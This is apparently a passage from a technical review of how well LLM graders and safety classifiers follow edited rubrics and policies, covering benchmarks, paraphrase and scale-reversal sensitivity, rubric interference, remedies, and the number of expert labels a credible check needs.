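The facts are the same under every policy, so a label can flip only because the policy changed. The benchmark has 2,000 prompts but only 265 images, and 262 of the images are safe under some prompts and unsafe under others.

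The Policy Shift Score groups prompts by image and risk category. Within each group $g$, it takes every pair of prompts with opposite labels and computes the share in which the model answers both correctly. It then averages over the groups:

$$\text{PSS} = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G} \frac{1}{|P_g|} \sum_{(i,j) \in P_g} \mathbf{1}[\hat y_i = y_i]\,\mathbf{1}[\hat y_j = y_j]$$

Here $G$ is the set of groups, $P_g$ the pairs in group $g$, $y_i$ the label for prompt $i$ and $\hat y_i$ the model's answer. The scores below are percentages, averaged over the two halves of the benchmark.

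| Model | Accuracy | F1 | Policy Shift Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 51.4 | 19.6 | 1.6 |
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B | 52.2 | 59.2 | 3.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.3 | 39.8 | 18.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.8 | 57.8 | 45.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (preview) | 74.2 | 70.6 | 50.6 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 78.1 | 76.9 | 72.1 |

GuardReasoner-VL-3B has a slightly higher F1 than GPT-5.4 but hardly ever gets both halves of a pair right. Llama Guard 4's score of 1.6 is less surprising, since Meta trained it on a fixed list of hazards. PolicyShiftGuard-7B started as Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which scored 4.8 before the researchers trained it on matched pairs of policies.

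PolicyShiftGuard had an advantage because its training resembled the benchmark. Half of the benchmark uses policies from families in its training data, and the other half uses new ones. On the new policies, it still had the best Policy Shift Score, at 70.4 compared with 55.9 for Gemini, but Gemini was more accurate on individual prompts, at 78.3% compared with 69.9%. A developer needs both figures because a grader can follow policy changes well and still make many errors on individual prompts.

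People answered 88% of prompts correctly in one half of the benchmark and 90% in the other. The researchers did not compute a Policy Shift Score for people, but it would be about 79 if their errors were independent. The labels could also contain mistakes that all three vision models shared. Moderating images is also quite different from grading text.

### Newer graders and real revisions

The evidence on newer text graders is more encouraging. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) had five models each judge 200 records of AI agents' actions, first under a strict policy and then under a lenient one. Both policies covered the same risks, but the lenient one replaced wording such as "any violation" with "clear and significant violations".

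| Grader | Verdicts that changed | Unsafe to safe | Safe to unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.0% | 64 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 35.0% | 70 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59.0% | 118 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 61.5% | 122 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 70.5% | 141 | 0 |

All but one of the 516 changes went in the right direction, so these graders clearly respond to the policy. It is less clear whether they changed the right verdicts. If a grader became more lenient about everything, all of its changes would also go in the right direction, and the share of changed verdicts varied so widely that the graders cannot all have used the same new threshold. A shift in the tone of a whole policy is probably also easier to follow than one new exception.

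None of these experiments followed a criterion through a real revision by its authors. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* comes closer. It tests checks for deciding whether to accept a revised rubric, using three graders and 20 chains of successive revisions, 12 of them synthetic and 8 with human labels. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) covers the opposite case, in which the standard stays fixed and the grader changes.

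### Why an old rule persists

A general-purpose grader carries nothing over from one request to the next. After a rubric is edited, an old rule can therefore persist only in the model's weights, through pretraining or later fine-tuning, or in the prompt, through examples that nobody updated.

The best evidence concerns beliefs that graders learned in pretraining. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested 13 graders that compare answers to factual questions with a reference answer. Across four sets of questions, they replaced the reference with either a plausible alternative or a random one of the same type, such as another person's name. For example, if the goalkeeper Jens Lehmann replaces Gianluigi Buffon as the reference, the grader should pass answers that name Lehmann and fail those that name Buffon, regardless of what it learned in pretraining.

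GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 27 to 49 points with random replacements and by 8 to 22 points with plausible ones. On science questions with random replacements, it fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, about what GPT-4o would have scored by rejecting every answer. Across the graders, the drop was especially large for answers that matched the new reference. GPT-5's accuracy fell by at most 2.8 points in any comparison.

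In a further test, the researchers picked questions on which a grader's own answer differed from the original reference, and made the grader's answer the new reference. The loss of accuracy almost disappeared, so the graders could evidently follow the procedure and had trouble only when the reference contradicted their beliefs. The loss was also larger when the replacement was a famous person, and smaller on questions about facts that change quickly, where a grader's beliefs are probably weaker. Larger models were not consistently better, and some did worse than smaller models from the same family.

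These beliefs were about facts, and the replacement references were false, so a grader might have taken the references for mistakes. Beliefs about how a good response should look may work differently, but if they don't, graders should find it easier to follow an edit that moves a criterion towards common practice than one that moves it away. A short apology in a refusal is a familiar convention, so a grader might easily keep applying the old apology criterion. It might have no trouble with an edit in the opposite direction, but success there would be little evidence of how it handles this one.

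The evidence on fine-tuning is less direct. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) compared three safety classifiers on a clause that treats agreeing to help with a harmful request as a violation, even if the response contains nothing harmful. Two, Llama Guard 3 and Beaver, were trained only on categories of harmful content. On one data set, their detection rate was about 12 percentage points lower for this clause than for the clauses in their training. WildGuard, which was trained on such cases, caught 91% of them.

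This shows that a classifier's training leaves gaps where a new policy differs from the old one, but not that a fine-tuned grader ignores a new clause in its prompt, because the experiment introduced the new policy through labels. DynaGuard's result in the deletion test is closer to that case, and *LPG* concludes that fine-tuning had weakened the model's ability to reason about policies. But DynaGuard-8B and Qwen3-4B differ in size as well as training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of fine-tuning.

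Examples left over from the old rubric may cause a grader to keep applying the old wording, though none of these experiments tested this. Suppose the apology rubric still contains an example in which an apologetic refusal to an untroubled user receives the verdict "met". That example contradicts the revised text, so the grader can't follow both. Developers can measure the effect by running the grader on the flip cases with the old examples, with relabelled examples and with no examples. If accuracy is low only with the old examples, they are the cause.

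Most of this research therefore concerns general priors, and hardly any of it tests whether an earlier version of a criterion still influences the grader. The distinction matters to developers because removing old text from the prompt solves the problem if that text was the cause, but cannot change what a model learned in training.

### Changing the prompt

Relabelling or replacing the old examples should come first, because it takes little work and a contradictory prompt is a fault anyway. Examples alone may not be enough, since adding worked examples hardly helped when Lee and colleagues tried several prompts on GPT-4o. The table gives the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, when the reference changed.

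| Prompt | Science questions, random replacement | Science questions, plausible replacement | PopQA, random replacement | PopQA, plausible replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 48.7 | 22.0 | 27.1 | 10.9 |
| Stronger instruction | 34.1 | 20.2 | 18.5 | 10.4 |
| Worked examples | 49.2 | 26.6 | 25.9 | 12.4 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 66.2 | 17.8 | 15.7 | 2.3 |

PopQA is mostly "who" questions, and the people in it range from famous to obscure. A stronger instruction to follow the reference helped in every column, though much of the loss remained. Step-by-step reasoning helped a lot in some cases but made the worst case worse. Lee and colleagues found that reasoning tended to make GPT-4o rely more on its own beliefs when the conflict with them was large.

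Models trained to reason seem to benefit more reliably. Qwen3-30B lost 49.3 points on science questions with random replacements, while its reasoning version lost 13.8. On PolicyShiftBench, reasoning raised the Policy Shift Score of Qwen3.5-35B from 18.6 to 29.8, but it also increased the time per decision from about 0.1 seconds to about 13 seconds. After the first stage of its training, however, the specialised model PolicyShiftGuard-7B scored about 51 when it wrote out its reasoning and 70 when it answered directly.

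A grader should give its reasoning before its verdict. *SingGuard* (2026), which describes a safety classifier for text and images, warns that a quick initial verdict can anchor the reasoning that follows. The classifier's developers adjusted its training to weaken this effect. For an ordinary grader, asking for the reasoning first and the verdict last is enough.

Developers can also ask the grader which clause it applied, which exposes verdicts that are right for the wrong reason. In *AdaGuard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) had models judge agents' actions under lists of up to 100 rules and name every rule broken. GPT-5.2 was right about whether there was a violation in 76.1% of cases, but gave the exact list of broken rules in only 52.7%. In nearly a quarter of cases, it reached the correct verdict but gave the wrong list of rules.

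There is less evidence that citing a clause improves the verdict. *LPG*'s own model names the violated rules in each verdict and has an average accuracy of 84.5%, but it also differs from its competitors in its training data and in how it reasons, so the result can't be attributed to citation alone. Citation is still an easy way to check for old wording, because the grader can quote the words that decided its verdict and a program can search the current rubric for them. A quotation that appears only in the old version is strong evidence that the grader is still applying it. A quotation from the current rubric proves little, since the grader may have picked the clause after reaching its verdict. Explanations have the same weakness. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) on gpt-oss-safeguard warns that the models' reasoning can contain policy language that is not in the policy they were given.

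### Training graders on altered policies

If a better prompt does not solve the problem, developers can use a grader trained to apply whatever policy it receives. OpenAI tested the two sizes of gpt-oss-safeguard by supplying several policies at once and counting an input as correct only if the model's verdict matched the gold label under all of them. The larger model was right on 46.3% of inputs and the smaller on 43.6%, compared with 32.5% and 32.1% for the general models OpenAI trained them from. GPT-5 with reasoning reached 43.2%, and an internal OpenAI model reached 52.2%.

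The extra training clearly helped, but the absolute scores are hard to judge because OpenAI does not say how many policies came with each input. If errors were independent, 46.3% would correspond to an accuracy of 92.6% on each policy with ten policies, or 77% with three. The policies may also have interfered with one another, since *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that a grader's verdict on one criterion can shift with the other criteria in the request. The test also compares different policies, not two versions of the same policy, so it does not measure how well the models follow an edit.

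Other developers train on altered versions of a policy. For *CoPE*, they wrote a moderate policy for each kind of harmful content and then four stricter or more permissive ones. For some kinds, they also made versions that differed in a single definition, such as by removing one protected group. This gave 15 to 25 versions in all, with separate labels for the same content under each. A model that learned a fixed idea of hate speech would get many of these labels wrong, so CoPE had to use the policy's text. On policies and content held back from training, CoPE had an F1 of 91% for hate speech and 73% for harassment, compared with 87% and 30% for GPT-4o. The paper does not report pair scores, which would have tested its main claim more directly.

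*SingGuard* also widens the scope of rules or adds exemptions, then relabels the same content after each edit. Its trained model was 74.2% accurate under changing rules, compared with 64.7% for Qwen3-VL-8B. *Shieldstral* (2026) uses a narrower contrast, pairing the same content with a definition it violates and a closely related one it does not.

Feng and colleagues trained AdaGuard on 10,939 examples. In some, they changed a permission, condition, threshold or exception in the policy but kept the record of the agent's actions, while in others they changed the actions and kept the policy. The table compares accuracy on their own test set and on DynaBench, which DynaGuard's developers built.

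| Model | AdaGuard's test set | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|
| AdaGuard-8B | 89.5% | 76.8% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 64.1% | 80.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.1% | 83.1% |

Each specialised model did better on the test set its own developers built, and GPT-5.2 beat both on DynaBench. Training on altered policies may therefore teach a model to handle the kinds of alteration it has seen more than it teaches the model to follow policies in general. Feng and colleagues also say they have not isolated which parts of the training produced the gains.

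The clearest evidence that paired training itself helps comes from *PolicyShiftGuard*. In the second stage of training, each image appears once with a policy that blocks it and once with a policy that permits it. The training minimises, among other terms,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}} = \max\big(0,\; m - [\,s(\text{unsafe} \mid q^+) - s(\text{unsafe} \mid q^-)\,]\big)$$

where $q^+$ is the prompt with the blocking policy, $q^-$ the prompt with the permitting one, and $s$ the model's score for the answer "unsafe". The penalty disappears only when the score under the blocking policy is higher by at least the margin $m$. A model that scores both prompts alike always pays the full penalty.

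When the researchers left this term out but kept the same additional data, the 7B model's average F1 fell from 72.9 before the second stage to 59.2, whereas with the term it rose to 76.9. The extra examples alone made the model worse, so the gain came from comparing the two policies directly.

### Correcting a frozen classifier

Developers who cannot retrain a classifier can sometimes correct its output. Sandoval and Topcu's method leaves the classifier as it is and trains a small additional model, called a probe, on its internal activations. The probe estimates the probability that the classifier's verdict agrees with the current policy:

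$$\hat p_v(z) = \sigma\big(w_v^\top z + b_v\big)$$

Here $z$ is the vector of activations the classifier uses to make its decision, $v$ is its verdict, $w_v$ and $b_v$ are weights learned from labelled examples, and $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability. After calibration, the system reverses any verdict whose probability of being right is below one half. This can work because a classifier's activations often contain information that its verdict doesn't reflect.

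"Safe" and "unsafe" verdicts have separate probes because a wrong "safe" verdict misses a violation, while a wrong "unsafe" verdict blocks something harmless. Using two probes instead of one increased agreement with the policy in all 60 of Sandoval and Topcu's comparisons.

The method raised agreement for all three classifiers on both data sets. Beaver gained the most, rising from 78.7% to 92.0%. The probes caught between 29% and 81% of the unsafe content that the classifier had missed, depending on the classifier and the data. The share of harmless content that the system blocked fell by up to 5.3 percentage points or rose by up to 7.0. For the two classifiers that had not learned the clause about agreeing to help with harmful requests, the 12-point gap on that clause shrank to 1.8 points or less on one data set, but some of it remained on the other.

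Another language model, GPT-5 Nano, labelled the probes' training data by applying the written policy. Its labels agreed fairly well with the human labels, with a kappa of 0.84 on one data set and 0.77 on the other. But if the labelling model misapplies an edited clause, the probes will learn the same error and apply it to every verdict. Expert labels would avoid this, but a gold set of a few hundred responses is small for training a probe with several thousand weights. Developers also cannot test the corrected grader on labels they used to train the probes. The method requires access to the classifier's activations, so it does not work with a grader available only through a company's API.

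## Sensitivity to small changes in the rubric's text

A grader can also fail in the opposite way, by changing its verdicts when the rubric's wording changes but its meaning does not. A good score on the gold set may then depend on wording that happened to work, and a later edit that only tidies the text could lower the score.

### Testing with paraphrases

The test starts with several paraphrases of the revised criterion. Experts should confirm that the paraphrases are equivalent to it by labelling the same responses under each wording, because small differences are easy to miss. For example, suppose the repaired apology criterion says that a refusal contains a short apology "if and only if" the user has mentioned personal distress, and a paraphrase requires a short apology if the user has mentioned distress "and no apology otherwise". A long apology to a user who has not mentioned distress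 literally satisfies the first wording, because it is not a short apology, but it violates the second.

The developer then runs the grader on the same responses under every wording, and runs at least one wording twice. The cost of rewording is

$$\Delta = A_{\text{repeat}} - A_{\text{reworded}}$$

where $A_{\text{repeat}}$ is the share of responses that receive the same verdict when the text is identical, and $A_{\text{reworded}}$ is the share that receive the same verdict under two different wordings. If these are 97% and 91%, rewording costs 6 percentage points. The second figure also helps to interpret control cases. If paraphrasing alone changes 9% of verdicts and the real edit changes 10% of control verdicts, the new meaning is probably responsible for few of those changes.

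Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, ran this test on 25 graders and 880 items, using two instructions for each item and repeating both. The average loss from rewording was 18.1 points when graders rated a summary's coherence on a 1-to-5 scale, 5.7 when they judged whether a statement was true, 4.5 when they chose the better of two responses and 3.4 when they chose the more relevant of two passages. Models from the same company tend to behave alike. After allowing for this, the researchers found that only the first two losses clearly exceeded the 2-point threshold they had set for a meaningful effect.

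The drop in a grader's agreement after rewording can mislead if the grader often contradicts itself on identical text. On coherence, Llama 3 8B always repeated its rating when the text was identical but matched it only 66.8% of the time after rewording, a drop of 33.2 points. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched its rating less often after rewording, at 61.6%, but its drop was only 5.4 points because its agreement on identical text was just 67.0%. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore do not interpret a result if agreement on identical text is below 90%.

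Repeat agreement depends on the grader's settings and on the cases. Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) ran identical prompts five times in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* and measured Fleiss' kappa, a chance-corrected measure of agreement among more than two sets of ratings. Kappa was 0.89 with almost no randomness in the models' output and 0.39 at a common, more random setting. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a specialised grading model changed about 3% of its verdicts at least once over five runs, always on cases where its estimated probability of "met" was close to one half. A gold set full of boundary cases will therefore show lower repeat agreement than ordinary traffic, so the developer should measure both terms of the formula on the same responses.

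Running one wording many times cannot replace testing paraphrases, because it measures only randomness in the output. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) also warns that three wordings are too few to estimate precisely how much the phrasing matters.

Errors in the paraphrases can look like errors in the grader. Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew an earlier version of their benchmark partly because one instruction had reversed the meaning of "yes" and "no", which inflated disagreement for every grader. In the current version, a program checks that both instructions allow the same answers without reversing their meaning, but no independent person has confirmed that the instructions require the same judgment.

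Subasic and colleagues had three annotators compare the wordings in pairs. The annotators gave them an average of 76 out of 100 for requiring the same task, which is high but not perfect. In one pair, a response must be "understandable" under one version and "clear and easy to comprehend" under the other, which is arguably a higher bar. But differences in meaning probably explain only a small part of the result, because people who rated responses under the same set of wordings had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.80, while five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, averaged 0.40.

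The models were most consistent when judging whether an answer followed from supplied evidence (0.69) and least consistent when judging the overall quality of a dialogue (0.26). Two wordings' similarity, as scored by a standard text-similarity model, hardly predicted whether they would produce the same verdicts, so a developer can't assume that a close paraphrase will leave the verdicts unchanged.

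### Negations, conditions and exceptions

Many edits change only a criterion's grammar. Han and Kim (2026), in *Same Rule, Different Verdicts*, wrote each of 12 criteria for emotional-support conversations in four forms: an affirmative requirement, its negated equivalent, a requirement with a condition ("if the client has not asked for advice"), and the same requirement with the condition rewritten as an exception ("this does not apply if the client has asked for advice"). Six inexpensive models judged Korean conversations under each form, with the rubric in Korean or in English.

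With English rubrics, models changed their verdicts in 12.1% of the comparisons between affirmative and negated forms, and in 11.0% of those between conditions and exceptions. With Korean rubrics, the figures were 14.1% and 14.9%. If the two forms are equivalent, at least one verdict in each changed pair is wrong, so we can infer from a 12% rate of change that the error rate is at least 6%, even without expert labels. Some of these changes would have occurred on identical text, although five of the six models were quite consistent when the researchers repeated the same request. Claude wrote all the criteria and no person reviewed them beforehand, so a few pairs may differ in meaning.

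In one case, a counsellor had summarised the conversation in the final turn. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly returned "met" under the affirmative rule in Korean, but returned "violated" under a rule that the counsellor "does not finish the final turn without summarizing". Its explanation correctly stated that the counsellor had summarised, but it applied the rule backwards. Claude Opus 5.5, a stronger model that reasoned before answering, never changed its verdict between affirmative and negated forms in English, but changed it in 3.5% of constructed cases in Korean.

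Han and Kim advise stating requirements affirmatively where possible. The apology criterion needs a condition however it is worded, but the developers could split it into two affirmative criteria, one requiring an apology to distressed users and one requiring a plain refusal to all other users.

### Reversing the scale

A five-point scale can run from 1 for very poor to 5 for excellent or the other way round, and a grader that follows the descriptions should judge a response the same way in both directions. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, tested this on seven graders and five benchmarks. They kept the criteria and reversed only the numbers, then converted each reversed score $s^r$ back to the usual direction:

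$$\tilde{s}^{\,r} = (s_{\min} + s_{\max}) - s^r$$

On a five-point scale, a reversed score $s^r$ converts to $6 - s^r$, so a 1 that means "excellent" becomes a 5. The researchers also ran the normal scale twice. The deficit is the difference between the agreement of those two runs and the agreement after reversal. This is the same formula used for paraphrases, but with a reversed scale instead of a new wording.

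The deficit was positive in 34 of the 35 combinations of grader and benchmark and zero in the other. It exceeded 0.02, the researchers' practical threshold, in 30 combinations, and in 25 of those the 95% interval was also entirely above zero. The table shows six of the graders on SummEval, a collection of news summaries. Small differences in the last digit are due to rounding.

| Grader | Agreement, same scale twice | Agreement, normal and reversed | Deficit |
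|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.901 | 0.652 | 0.249 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.977 | 0.808 | 0.169 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.782 | 0.705 | 0.077 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.862 | 0.819 | 0.042 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.796 | 0.755 | 0.042 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.806 | 0.779 | 0.027 |

The subtraction changes how Gemma-4-31B and GPT-5.4 compare. Their agreement after reversal is almost the same, at 0.808 and 0.819, and is the highest of the seven graders. But Gemma nearly always repeats its own score when nothing changes, so reversal must have caused most of its disagreements. GPT-5.4 gives a different score on about 14% of cases even when nothing changes, and reversal adds only about 4 percentage points. Gemma's deficit is four times as large, which puts it sixth of the seven.

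The deficit measures how sensitive a grader is to the scale, not how reliable it is overall. A developer who never intends to reverse the scale might still prefer Gemma, which is much more consistent on a fixed rubric.

Larger models were not reliably steadier. The 122-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 had a larger deficit than the 27-billion-parameter version on four of the five benchmarks. The type of criterion had a more consistent effect. On SummEval, six of the seven graders (all but GPT-5.4) had their smallest deficit on consistency, which a grader can check against the source article, and their largest on coherence or relevance, which need a more general judgment.

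A likely cause is that high numbers nearly always mean good scores in the text these models learned from. This would be another case of graders following a learned convention over the written rubric. The experiment measures the disagreement but does not identify its cause. It also covers only numerical scores, so it does not show how often graders confuse "met" and "not met" when a criterion describes a fault.

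### A "strict" preamble on two exams

Some short edits look like changes of tone but alter the grading rule. In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026) added a preamble to prompts for grading university exams. In it, they told the grader that it was a "HARSH teaching assistant" and should award the minimum defensible score for incomplete, buggy or deviating work, and never give partial credit if a task did not run correctly. The rubric still divided each question into parts that could earn partial marks.

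In the first exam, on computer vision, two people had marked each of 570 students on a 35-mark scale, and their totals differed by 2.61 marks on average. The researchers considered a grader unusable if its average error against the mean human mark was 8 marks or more. The preamble made 14 of 17 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) unusable by this standard. Three of them gave nearly every student zero.

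The strongest closed models became harsher but stayed within the limit. GPT-5.5's average error rose from 2.43 marks to 4.43, Claude Opus 5's from 3.54 to 5.17, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 1.86 to 2.75. These changes still matter, since GPT-5.5's error went from slightly below the difference between two human graders to well above it.

Some of the measured error may come from the model following the preamble's instruction to withhold partial credit. The human graders had no such instruction, so a model that followed it exactly should give lower marks than they did. But students averaged about 26 marks out of 35, and no sensible reading of the preamble would give all of them zero.

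To find the cause, the researchers changed the parts separately. Replacing "HARSH" with "FAIR", "STRICT" or "RIGOROUS" while keeping the two policy sentences moved the average error by only about 1 to 2 marks, and Mistral-Small-24B still refused to grade with "FAIR". On three models, the opening description alone moved the error by less than 2 marks, while the two policy sentences together raised it to between 20 and 26. The ban on partial credit alone made two of the three models stop grading. On the third, the sentence about minimum scores did slightly more harm than the ban.

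The ban contradicts the rubric's scheme for partial marks, but that conflict does not fully explain the results. In two runs that the researchers examined by hand, 20% and 43% of the submissions that received zero had explanations listing partial credit. Removing the breakdown of partial marks should have ended the conflict, but it made the results worse in all five model families they tested.

The same preamble had a different effect on a second exam, in machine learning, with 1,038 students. It made ten of the 17 open-weight models less accurate and seven more accurate. Under the neutral prompt, 15 of the 17 had given marks that were too high, so marking more harshly cancelled some of the error. No model improved on the first exam, where none had been very generous.

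A developer who tested the preamble only on the second exam, with one of those seven models, would have concluded that it improved grading. The same edit can therefore pass on one task and fail on another, even with the same grader. If a criterion applies to several kinds of request, the gold set should cover each of them. The results should include the direction of the errors as well as their size, because an improvement that comes from two opposite errors cancelling will disappear when either one changes.

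### How one criterion affects another

When a grader judges several criteria in one request, editing one criterion can also change the verdicts on the others. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* calls this rubric interference. The study compared verdicts on a criterion judged alone with verdicts on the same criterion judged in a full list. It also varied the list's length and order and added irrelevant criteria from other conversations. The table shows how often Qwen3-32B gave the same result on a criterion. ResearchQA, a set of scientific questions, uses scores from 0 to 4, so exact matches are harder to get than with HealthBench's yes/no verdicts.

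| Change to the request | HealthBench | ResearchQA |
|---|---|---|
| From one criterion at a time to the full list | 88.7% | 72.0% |
| Different order | 90.0% | 74.0% |
| Irrelevant criteria added | 89.2% | 72.6% |

Randomness did not cause the changes in verdicts, because every model in the study gave the same verdict at least 98% of the time when a request was repeated. When Qwen3-32B graded criteria in a full list instead of in separate requests, only 36% of HealthBench conversations kept the same verdict on every criterion. This share can be low even when agreement on each criterion is high. With 88.7% agreement on each of ten criteria, all ten would stay unchanged only 30% of the time if the changes were independent. Still, scattered changes can alter many rewards slightly.

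People have a similar weakness, the halo effect, in which their impression of one quality affects their scores for others. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared 12 graders with two human raters on several qualities of school essays. On one set of essays, every grader showed less of this effect than either human rater. Experts who label every criterion in a rubric at once may therefore also change their labels on criteria that nobody edited.

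If a new order or a few irrelevant lines change a tenth of the verdicts, rewriting one criterion could plausibly change verdicts on the unedited ones, though the interference experiments did not test this. When the apology criterion grows from one condition to two, the developer should therefore also compare the grader's verdicts before and after the edit on every unedited criterion, such as judgmental language. The developer should subtract repeat disagreement here too, and have experts review some of the verdicts that changed.

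### Remedies and their costs

Putting each criterion in its own request prevents interference between criteria, but the grader has to process the whole conversation again each time. In one comparison on school essays, scoring each quality separately used about 5,800 tokens (pieces of text a model processes) per essay, compared with about 1,400 for a single overall score.

Separate requests usually made graders more accurate in the study by Huynh and colleagues, but in *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of 12 graders, they lowered macro F1 by 3.0 points when the graders had to explain their verdicts. Without explanations, the difference was 0.2 points. A grader may benefit from seeing related criteria together, for instance when two criteria cover different parts of the same subject. A developer should therefore compare both formats on the gold set before switching.

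Averaging the grader's scores over several wordings of the rubric reduces the influence of any one phrase. Five wordings take five times as much compute as one, although Subasic and colleagues describe a selective method that keeps 86% of the gain in robustness for about twice the compute of a single wording. Averaging does not correct a misreading that all the wordings produce, and developers have to rewrite every paraphrase whenever the rule changes.

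For numerical scores, Kim and colleagues suggest averaging the results from the normal and reversed scales, which takes two runs instead of one. Compared with one run on the normal scale, this improved agreement with human ratings in 13 of 14 combinations of grader and benchmark. On benchmarks that compare two responses, it improved accuracy in 17 of 21 combinations. Much of the benefit may come from using two runs. In 20 further comparisons with the same number of runs, mixing the directions never clearly beat both alternatives (two normal runs and two reversed runs).

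If averaging verdicts for every response is too expensive, unstable verdicts can help identify which responses people should review. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) combines such instability with other signs of doubt from a panel of graders. On a set of multiple-choice questions, the panel was wrong on 23% of items overall but on only 6% of the half that the method ranked safest.

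A fixed scoring specification leaves less of the rubric open to interpretation. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) introduces RULERS, a system in which a language model converts a rubric into a checklist with rules about what evidence each item needs. The system uses the same checklist for every response and stores it with a hash, a short code that reveals any later change. The grader marks each item 0, 1 or 2 and quotes supporting text, which a program checks against the response. A statistical model fitted to 200 human-scored examples then converts the results to the human scale.

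The researchers tested RULERS on four tasks with the original rubric, the same rubric in reverse order and a paraphrase, using GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Its agreement with human scores stayed fairly stable, while agreement tended to vary more for methods that relied more directly on the rubric's text. The difference was smaller on a task with a short, simple rubric. Stable agreement is weaker evidence than a paraphrase test that compares scores on individual responses, because those scores can change in both directions while overall agreement stays the same.

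Keeping the checklist fixed also improved accuracy. When the grader interpreted the raw rubric afresh each time, quadratic weighted kappa (a version of Cohen's kappa that counts large disagreements more heavily) fell from 0.708 to 0.677 on essays and from 0.614 to 0.548 on descriptions of structured data. On essays, RULERS used about 4,800 tokens per response, more than three times as many as giving a single overall score.

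The specification stays fixed only until the next edit. When the researchers converted the same rubrics three times, the checklists always had 20 items, but the mix of evidence rules varied a lot on some tasks. A developer who edits one criterion and converts the whole rubric again may therefore change how the system grades the other criteria. Editing the affected checklist items by hand would avoid this.

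Light fine-tuning can make a grader much steadier. Habibullah and colleagues fine-tuned five small open-weight models on about 3,900 human-graded answers from the two exams, using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original model unchanged. On students whose answers were not used in training, the models' average errors fell to between 1.75 and 2.01 marks on the first exam and between 3.29 and 3.53 on the second. Two human graders differed by 2.83 marks on the first exam and 5.19 on the second for the same students. Training on one exam alone also reduced the average error on the other, from 7.95 to 5.36 marks in one direction and from 5.54 to 3.57 in the other.

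*Mitigating Rubric Interference* fine-tunes a grader, without human labels, so that its analysis of each criterion in a full list resembles the one it would give if it saw that criterion alone. With Qwen3-8B, the share of ResearchQA answers on which every score matched rose from 22% to 59%, but Qwen3-32B did not improve on HealthBench. The trained graders also write longer analyses, which cost more to produce. If a grader misreads a criterion shown alone, this training will teach it to misread that criterion in a list as well.

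After the exam training, the three harsh preambles changed the average error by at most 0.32 marks. The researchers present this as a repair, and it is one when the change of tone is accidental. But the strict preamble also added a rule about partial credit, which had almost no effect on the fine-tuned graders. A developer who intended that rule would have a grader that still applied the old one. Fine-tuning on labels from one version of a rubric may therefore remove sensitivity to wording by making the grader less responsive to the rubric itself, so a fine-tuned grader needs testing on flip cases as well as paraphrases.

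## How many expert labels a credible check needs

The number of labels a developer needs depends on the claim they want to make. Forty labels can show that a grader does much better than a coin toss, but not that it almost never applies the old rule. Developers should therefore write down the claim and calculate how many labels it requires before the experts start labeling.

### Overall agreement

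Suppose the claim is that the grader agrees with experts on about 90% of ordinary traffic. A random sample gives an estimate, $\hat p$, of the true share. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends reporting a standard error with every result. For pass/fail data this is $\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, where $n$ is the number of labels. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate. This works for large samples, but if the grader agrees with experts on 27 of 30 responses, the interval runs from 79% to 101%.

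Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, compared many kinds of interval in simulations. For pass/fail results on fewer than 100 cases, the paper recommends the Wilson interval, which never goes above 100%:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

If the grader agrees with experts on 90% of the labeled responses, the 95% confidence interval for the agreement rate is about 74% to 97% with 30 labels, 83% to 94% with 100, and 87% to 93% with 400. With 30 labels, a developer can't rule out that the grader errs on one response in four. A hundred labels are enough to claim "roughly 90%" agreement, but halving the interval's width again requires about four times as many.

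Sensitivity and specificity each depend on only part of the sample. If 90% of responses should pass, a random sample of 100 contains about ten that should fail. A grader that correctly fails nine of the ten has an estimated specificity of 90%, with an interval from 60% to 98%.

### Errors on flip cases

A developer who has just edited a criterion usually wants to claim that the grader almost never keeps the old rule. Suppose it makes no errors on $n$ independent flip cases. If its true error rate were $e$, the chance of such a clean result would be $(1-e)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

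$$e = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If the grader matches the expert label on all 60 sampled flip cases (responses whose correct grade changes when the rubric is edited), its error rate on such cases is below about 5%, with 95% confidence. If 4% of responses flip, a developer who samples at random needs about 1,500 labels to find 60 flip cases. Searching for likely flip cases first takes far fewer labels, but the 5% bound then covers only the kinds of case that the search can find.

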